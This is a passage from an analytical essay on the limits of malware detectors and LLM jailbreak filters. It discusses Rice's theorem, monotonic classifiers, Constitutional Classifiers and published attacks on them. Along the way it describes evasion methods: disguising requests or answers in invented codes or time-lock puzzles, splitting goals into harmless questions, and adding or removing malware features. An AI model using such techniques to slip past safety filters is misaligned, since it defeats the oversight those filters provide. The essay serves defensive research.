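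A bound on the probability that a random rewording gets past a filter doesn't prove that none will. If a request has 10³¹ equally likely rewordings and 10²⁸ of them get past the filter, the rate is only 0.1%. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found this pattern in text classifiers. In 90.66% of the sets of altered texts it examined, a random substitution had less than a 10% chance of doing damage, yet almost all the sets contained damaging substitutions.

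GPT-4o showed a similar difference in tests by Addepalli and colleagues. It gave harmful answers to few of their reworded questions, but most of the original requests had at least one rewording that got a harmful answer.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the defender chose. A jailbreaker may write something that the defender's language model would almost never produce, so statistical bounds are more useful for predicting how often ordinary users will encounter failures than for stopping someone who is looking for them.

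### What no detector can decide

An exact definition by behaviour is hard to use for programs because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Henry Rice proved this in the 1950s, and it is why Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests.

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it encrypts a victim's files. If such a test existed, it could also determine whether any harmless program ever finishes running. Someone could apply the test to a new program that runs the harmless one and then encrypts the files, since the new program encrypts them only if the harmless one finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

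By Rice's theorem, no useful detector can be robust to every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour, so no certificate can guarantee such robustness. A detector with this robustness would give the same label to any two programs with the same behaviour. Its label would then be a property of behaviour that an algorithm can decide. By the theorem, such a property holds either for all programs or for none, so the detector would have to give every program the same label.

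Fred Cohen made a related argument in *Computer Viruses* (1984) about programs that spread by copying themselves into others. If a detector recognised every virus and never raised a false alarm, someone could in principle write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong, so no such detector can exist.

Cohen's argument and Rice's theorem both concern a detector that must give the right answer for every possible program. Cohen's argument also needs a program that can run the detector. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but in practice it has far too many possible states to check them all.

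### Caution and its price

These results do not rule out a detector whose only errors are false alarms. It could approve only the programs that it can prove do not behave like a certain piece of malware, and flag everything else. It would catch every disguised version of that malware, because no valid proof could exist for one. But it would also flag every harmless program for which it could not find a proof, including Cohen's program, which would not spread once flagged.

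Chen and colleagues made a milder version of this trade for PDF files. Their sets include altered documents that no longer work as malware, which they accept as long as false alarms on harmless documents stay rare. Training against larger sets did increase false alarms:

| Changes used in training | Harmless files flagged | Malware certified against insertions in one branch | Malware certified against insertions in all branches |
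|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Insertions or deletions in one branch | 0.56% | 91.86% | 0% |
| The same, plus insertions in all branches | 1.89% | 99.00% | 88.99% |
| Insertions in all branches but one | 2.30% | 92.21% | 99.91% |

Most PDF files are harmless, so even the low false-alarm rates of these four detectors can produce many false alarms. A service that scans a million harmless files a day would wrongly flag about 700 with the ordinary detector and about 23,000 with the one in the last row. Erase-and-check similarly accepts more false alarms in exchange for robustness, since it blocks any prompt from which it can recover a flagged request.

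### Filters that cannot read the message

Cautious approximation is harder for language models, because their users can choose how to encode a message. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering a model's answers is undecidable in general, because an answer may contain a program and no filter can decide what every program does.

They also argue that a filter that checks only the answer can't determine what it conveys, because any harmless text could stand for a harmful one under a suitable decoding rule. If the perturbation set for a forbidden message contains every text that could encode it, the set contains practically every text. A filter certified for that set would have to block practically all answers.

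This assumes that the filter doesn't know the rule and that the model can apply it. A filter that also sees the prompt may find the rule there, although two parties can use cryptography to communicate in ways an observer can't decode. The assumption about the model has become more realistic since 2023. Li and colleagues used examples to teach Gemini 3 Flash an invented code, and its scores on three harmless tests in that code differed from its plain-English scores by only 7.3, 0.0 and 2.0 percentage points. But the code was deliberately simple, and a filter could learn it too.

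*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that use less computing power than the model they protect. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long calculation that extra machines do not speed up. A model with enough computing time can recover a hidden request and act on it, while a filter that runs for less time cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

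The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a common but unproved assumption in cryptography. It shows that this kind of filtering fails for some models, but not that any particular chatbot is one of them. A defender could avoid the result by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, though this would be expensive. The model could also judge the request itself after recovering it, which fits the paper's conclusion that a system's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence.

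If the result applies to a model, a set defined by what a prompt gets that model to do will include prompts that a weaker filter cannot recognise. The filter could still have a certificate for the set, but only by also blocking the harmless prompts it cannot tell apart from the harmful ones.

### When the same text has two labels

Some texts have no single true label, although definitions by meaning usually assume that every text has one. For example, a pupil who wants to forge a sick note and an honest parent may ask for one in exactly the same words. The edit distance and the embedding distance between their requests are then both zero, and no set of texts can include one request and exclude the other.

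Some programs have the same problem. A technician may use remote-control software to repair a customer's computer, and a stalker may use the same software to spy on a former partner.

Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for the sick note, 95 are parents and five are forgers. A chatbot that always writes the note helps the five forgers, and one that always refuses turns away the 95 parents. A certificate can guarantee that the chatbot does one or the other consistently, but no classifier that sees only the text can make fewer than five errors per 100 requests.

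Developers can avoid this by basing the label mainly on what the answer would make possible, as in the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe. Such a label depends much less on who is asking, so most texts could have a single label. A certificate would then guarantee consistent treatment under the policy, but people could still misuse permitted answers, as they can when they split a goal into harmless questions.

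The classifier could also use information about the person, such as whether the school has confirmed that an account belongs to a parent. It would then compute *f(x, p)*, where *p* is this information, and the perturbation set would have to specify how an attacker can change *p* as well as *x*. A certificate that treats *p* as fixed does not cover a pupil who borrows her mother's phone and uses the confirmed parent account on it.

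## Do defences work better when they target what attackers cannot change?

Nobody has an exact description of all the programs that do the same thing, or of all the requests that serve the same purpose. A detector would not need one if it relied only on what attackers cannot change, because their other changes would not affect it. For example, ransomware has to encrypt files, and a jailbreaker has to get a useful answer. Malware researchers have tried several versions of this idea and measured their drawbacks.

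### Evidence that can only count against a program

Many changes to a program are easy in one direction only. An attacker can make malware open an extra file and ignore the contents, but ransomware can't stop opening files. Anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, and hardly anyone can forge one. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. Its features are set up so that the cheap changes can only raise their values, and its malicious score never falls when a feature's value rises. In symbols, if no feature of *x′* is lower than the same feature of *x*, then

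*f(x) ≤ f(x′)*.

A classifier with this property is monotonic.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a program and flags any program that scores 1 or more. Encrypting many files counts +2, deleting old copies counts +1, and having a help menu counts −2.5, because legitimate programs often have one. A monotonic detector can't use the negative weight, so the help menu counts 0. Another monotonic detector replaces the help menu with "lacks a trusted signature", which counts +2, and flags programs that score 4 or more.

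| Program | Ordinary detector | Monotonic detector | Monotonic detector with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 3.0, flagged | 3.0, flagged | 5.0, flagged |
| The same ransomware with a help menu added | 0.5, passes | 3.0, flagged | 5.0, flagged |
| A signed backup program with a help menu | 0.5, passes | 3.0, flagged | 3.0, passes |

A malware author can evade the ordinary detector by adding a menu. The first monotonic detector still catches the malware, but it also flags the backup program, and raising its threshold to clear the backup program would let the malware through too. Signatures solve this problem because they are evidence of honesty that a malware author can't easily add.

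Incer and colleagues examined an existing set of about 200,000 features to determine which ones an attacker could change with little effort, and in which direction. They dropped features that attackers could switch on and off at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and redesigned others. For instance, a program can load a library at startup or while running, and an attacker can easily swap one method for the other, so the researchers merged the two into a single feature. About half the features remained.

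Incer and colleagues tested the detector on programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. In their more realistic test, they trained it on older scans and tested it on newer ones. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. They call this difference the cost of security. Some of the difference may arise because their detector discarded features that the ordinary one used.

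A combined detector, which flags a program if either the monotonic or the ordinary detector does, recovered nearly all of the loss. It caught 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector caught 56%, and none of the easy changes on the researchers' list could hide those programs. An attacker might still disguise the other 17%.

These guarantees depend on the researchers' judgement of which changes are easy for an attacker. The researchers did not attack the detector, and their threat model excludes a malware author who finds an easy way to do without a tell-tale library. Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with the idea, likewise notes that an attacker could still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features.

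The same principle works for logs of a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky, describes a detector that reads the log while the program runs. New lines can only raise the malicious score, so once the detector flags a program, nothing the program does later can clear it. This detector also lost some accuracy.

### A certificate without a radius

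Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) state the argument in general form in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. If the classifier is monotonic and no change on a given list of attacker changes can lower any feature, then no sequence of those changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

This is a certificate whose perturbation set has no size limit. The attack that added a median of 2.10 MB of new sections was far outside RS-Del's certified radius, but additions of any size do not help an attacker evade a monotonic detector, provided that they can never lower the value of any feature. Many common features fail this condition. For example, an attacker can lower the *proportion* of a file made up of a certain byte by adding other bytes.

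Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector amounts to a monotonic classifier on suitable features. Their proof assumes that permitted changes never lower a robust detector's score, but their definition requires only that the score stay above the threshold. Replacing the score with the final verdict repairs the proof, but the repaired result gives a designer little help, because the "suitable feature" may be the robust detector's own verdict.

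Monotonic detectors give up some accuracy, but Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced this loss for Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position across all the features. It then adds up these maxima using weights that can't be negative. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower one, so the score can't fall.

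They trained it on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained | Monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |
| Weighted sum (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
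| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |

None of five attacks that add code from harmless apps evaded a monotonic detector. Monotonicity guarantees this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software was correct. The strongest attack evaded the unconstrained version of MalSets 96.5% of the time. Monotonic detectors miss more malware before any attack, and these rates exclude those misses.

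Part of the loss is unavoidable with a given set of features. If a harmless app has every feature a piece of malware has, plus some others, a monotonic detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. This was true of 32% of the malware with the 10,000 features the older detectors used. The figure fell to 3% with MalSets, which can take in any feature, including ones that first appear after training.

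Retraining can also narrow the gap. In another test, attackers disguised all new malware, and the monthly retraining data included some of the disguised apps, correctly labelled. The unconstrained detector then scored 36.7, close to the monotonic detector's 38.4. But when attackers disguised their apps more thoroughly, partly to avoid being selected for labelling, the unconstrained detector scored 30.3. Herzog and colleagues leave open how to handle attackers who remove malicious features without breaking the program.

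### Features that malware needs

Attackers sometimes remove parts of a file. EvadeML, an automated attack on detectors of malicious PDFs, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a document, then runs the result to check that it still does harm. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for features that survive these edits. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. One example is the entry that makes a PDF run a script when someone opens the file.

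They found only eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by one detector, SL2013, and seven among the 961 used by its successor, Hidost. They then trained both detectors against simulated attacks that changed features directly, with and without a rule that the conserved features had to stay fixed. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files each detector still caught when EvadeML tried to disguise them:

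| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
| Simulated attacks that could change any feature | 62 | 70 |
| Simulated attacks that left conserved features alone | 87 | 100 |
| EvadeML itself | 96 | 98 |

Knowing a handful of things that the attacker couldn't change made the simulated attacks much better practice for a real one.

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it was a poor detector. When set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Harmless documents also run scripts, so a feature that malware needs may do little to distinguish malware from harmless files. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the eight most useful features, only three were conserved.

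Conserved features can also fail against other attacks. Tong and colleagues tried one that hid scripts in parts of the document that SL2013 and Hidost did not examine, and another that exploited a flaw in a third detector's feature extractor. The second attack always evaded a detector built only on conserved features. The malicious script was still in the file, but the feature that should have recorded it was missing. Malware must keep its function, but a feature tied to that function is conserved only as long as the detector can reliably observe the function.

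Training a detector with the conserved features held fixed was much more reliable than having it use only those features. Against the attack that exploited the software flaw, such a detector still caught 98% of the files, presumably because it had learned to use other evidence too. Training on EvadeML itself gave narrower protection. In most tests with another attack, which only added features, detectors trained that way caught none of the disguised files, while Tong and colleagues' detectors caught all of them.

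### Training against attacks that could happen

Training a defence against real attacks requires many examples, which are slow to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic attacks, which are quicker to make, would do instead. For malware, an unrealistic example is a list of feature values that may not correspond to any working program. Their software could make one in 0.002 seconds, while altering a real program took 45.3 seconds.

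Unrealistic examples gave effective protection against realistic attacks when the task was detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They gave limited protection for text classification, and for malware they gave essentially none, no matter how many the researchers used.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example through the feature space. Unrealistic examples help if they move in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. In the malware test, they moved in different directions and much less far. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of features also matters. Training on simulated changes to features raised one PDF detector's robustness against EvadeML from 2% to 100%, and this training used no knowledge of which features were conserved.

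Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, found a way to keep the attacks realistic without altering real programs each time. They worked on a model used in a commercial antivirus product, which reads reports of what a program did when it ran. They first decided which changes to a report could result from changing a program while preserving its function:

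- An attacker may add entries of any kind, such as extra files opened.
- An attacker may replace most entries, for example by using a different file name.
- An attacker may not replace the system functions that the program calls, because this might break it.
- An attacker may not remove anything.

A program then learned by trial and error which permitted changes fooled the model. The researchers added its successes to the training data with the correct label, retrained the model, and repeated this 15 times. This took about 45 hours, while they estimate that altering and running real malware at every step would have taken seven years.

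Before this training, disguised reports evaded the model 73.8% of the time when the attacker could make up to 1,000 changes, and 80.2% of the time with up to 2,000. Afterwards, the rates were 0% and 1.6%. Conventional training, which used the model's gradients without accounting for what programs can do, left the rates at about 72%. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at 99%.

These results are much better than those of the monotonic detectors, with no loss of accuracy, but the test was easier in some ways. The malware came from only three families. The attacker in the final test was newly trained, but it used the same kind of search and the same list of changes as the one in training, and Tong and colleagues found that training on one attack can leave a detector open to another. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model's robustness equals the failure rate of the best possible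 attacker under their rules. An attacker that learns by trial and error may not be the best possible one, so its failure is evidence of robustness but not a certificate.

The training also changed what the model relied on. At first it relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can easily change. Later it relied on them less, and when its task was to tell malware families apart, system functions became the most important evidence. They were the only kind of entry the simulated attacker couldn't replace, so the model had learned to use something like a conserved feature without anyone specifying it.

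### What does a jailbreaker have to leave in place?

Monotonicity does not carry over well to rewording. An attacker can easily add to a program but can't easily remove what it needs, whereas an attacker who can change "close" to "shut" in a request can also change it back. A monotonic score could not fall after either change, so both versions would need the same score. A filter would then have to give every version of a request the same score, which brings back the problem of defining which requests mean the same thing.

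Additions to a prompt are more like additions to a program, and erase-and-check is monotonic in a limited sense. Once its underlying filter flags a request, adding up to *d* tokens cannot get that request through. Erase-and-check bases its decision on the most suspicious of the shortened prompts it checks, much as MalSets keeps the largest value from an app's features.

Removing the limit on *d* would mean blocking every prompt that contained a flagged request, even one that only quoted it. The words around a request can change what the whole prompt asks for, whereas adding a help menu to ransomware does not make it harmless. Ignoring the surrounding content therefore reduces accuracy more for prompts than for malware.

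In a jailbreak, the nearest equivalent of a conserved feature is the usefulness of the answer. An attacker can ask through a story, in another language or in an invented code, but the attack fails if the answer doesn't help them. A filter that checks answers therefore doesn't need to recognise every disguise of the question. Checking answers instead of questions is similar to detecting malware by what it does when run (dynamic detection) instead of by its code (static detection).

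Of the 20 published jailbreak defences that Xu and colleagues list, only four act after the model has produced an answer. Yet the researchers themselves judge whether an attack succeeded by examining the answer. A filter could apply nearly the same test, but it never sees the plain version of the request, so it would have to compare the answer with a description of forbidden content.

Checking a chatbot's answers works best when the harmful content has few legitimate uses. A filter that blocked every sick note would stop honest parents as well as forgers, just as the simple monotonic detector stopped the backup program. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are a better target, since very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for them.

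### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a defence of this kind for weapons-related content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer filter checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. As with Kaspersky's behaviour logs, the rest of the output could not reverse the verdict.

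The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models used it to generate many harmful and harmless examples, then translated them and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks. The filters were trained on the results. As in the training that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used, the examples are inputs an attacker could really send. But the rewordings did not come from an attacker that kept learning from the filter's mistakes.

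Anthropic first invited people to attack an early version by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The version that survived the first test was not practical, but a revised version was more usable. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, its filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight levels. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak.

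The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), changes what the filters examine. Its main classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some attacks had produced answers that seemed harmless on their own. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses signals from inside the model. Anthropic reports that it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses one-fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to read every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

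An outside test was less favourable. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute reported the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack didn't need access to the system's internals. But it set off the filters many times while searching, so a company could notice it by looking for patterns across many exchanges, which a filter that judges each exchange separately can't do.

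### Disguised answers, false alarms and ageing

A jailbreak has to keep the answer useful to the attacker, but it can change the answer's text. The attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form and decode it afterwards, much as a malware author can remove the feature that records a malicious PDF's script without removing the script. Having the filter read the whole exchange helps, because the prompt may contain the instructions for the disguise. This may not help if the filter is too weak to follow instructions that the model can follow, and the theoretical limits on such filters concern this case. A filter also can't block an answer that shows no sign of harm, such as one of several innocent answers that the attacker combines elsewhere.

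A low average rate of false alarms can hide a much higher rate for some users. Refusing an extra 0.38% of requests means 3,800 more refusals per million, and a total rate of 0.05% means 500. A filter for chemical weapons will rarely affect people who ask about cooking or spreadsheets. The refusals probably fall mostly on chemists, biologists and their students, whose refusal rate could be many times the average. Monotonic malware detectors have a similar bias, since they are most likely to wrongly flag harmless programs that do unusual things.

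Detectors also become outdated, even if they rely on features that are hard to change. Incer and colleagues trained their monotonic detector on scans from before March 2013 and tested it at several later dates. Its detection rate fell from 57% on the malware that came next to 44% on malware from June 2014, while false alarms rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's rate fell further, from 68% to 47%, but the monotonic detector still needed regular retraining. Its guarantee stops attackers from disguising detected malware by adding to it, but doesn't help with new malware that the detector misses from the start.

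A filter for a model's answers may age more slowly. Jailbreakers can invent new ways of asking every week, but the facts needed to make a particular weapon change much less. Defenders can also add a rule to the constitution and generate new training examples, which is quicker than collecting and labelling new malware. But new models may be able to disguise their answers in ways that older filters were not trained on.

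### How this compares with the evidence for certified defences

For malware, a monotonic detector provides both a certificate and a focus on what attackers can't change. Its perturbation set is far more relevant than a radius of 137 bytes because it includes the very large additions that worked best against other detectors. The set omits attacks that remove or replace features, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues partly covered by training. A certificate does not guarantee a good detector, and the most robust detector in the common test by Ponte and colleagues had no certificate.

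The choice between a proof and realistic testing is starker for language models. Erase-and-check's proof covers only short additions to an otherwise unchanged request. Constitutional Classifiers have no proof, but people spent thousands of hours attacking them and could paraphrase, translate, invent stories and combine methods, as real jailbreakers do. For a developer worried about such attackers, those tests are more informative than a proof about 20 added tokens.

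That evidence is less durable than a proof. Attackers are not a random sample, so a thousand failures don't limit the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 other recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Constitutional Classifiers have held up better against human attackers, at least for a narrow range of content. But the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack is a reason to treat the hours of failed attempts as a measure of how much work a jailbreak takes, and that work may decrease as attackers automate more of it.
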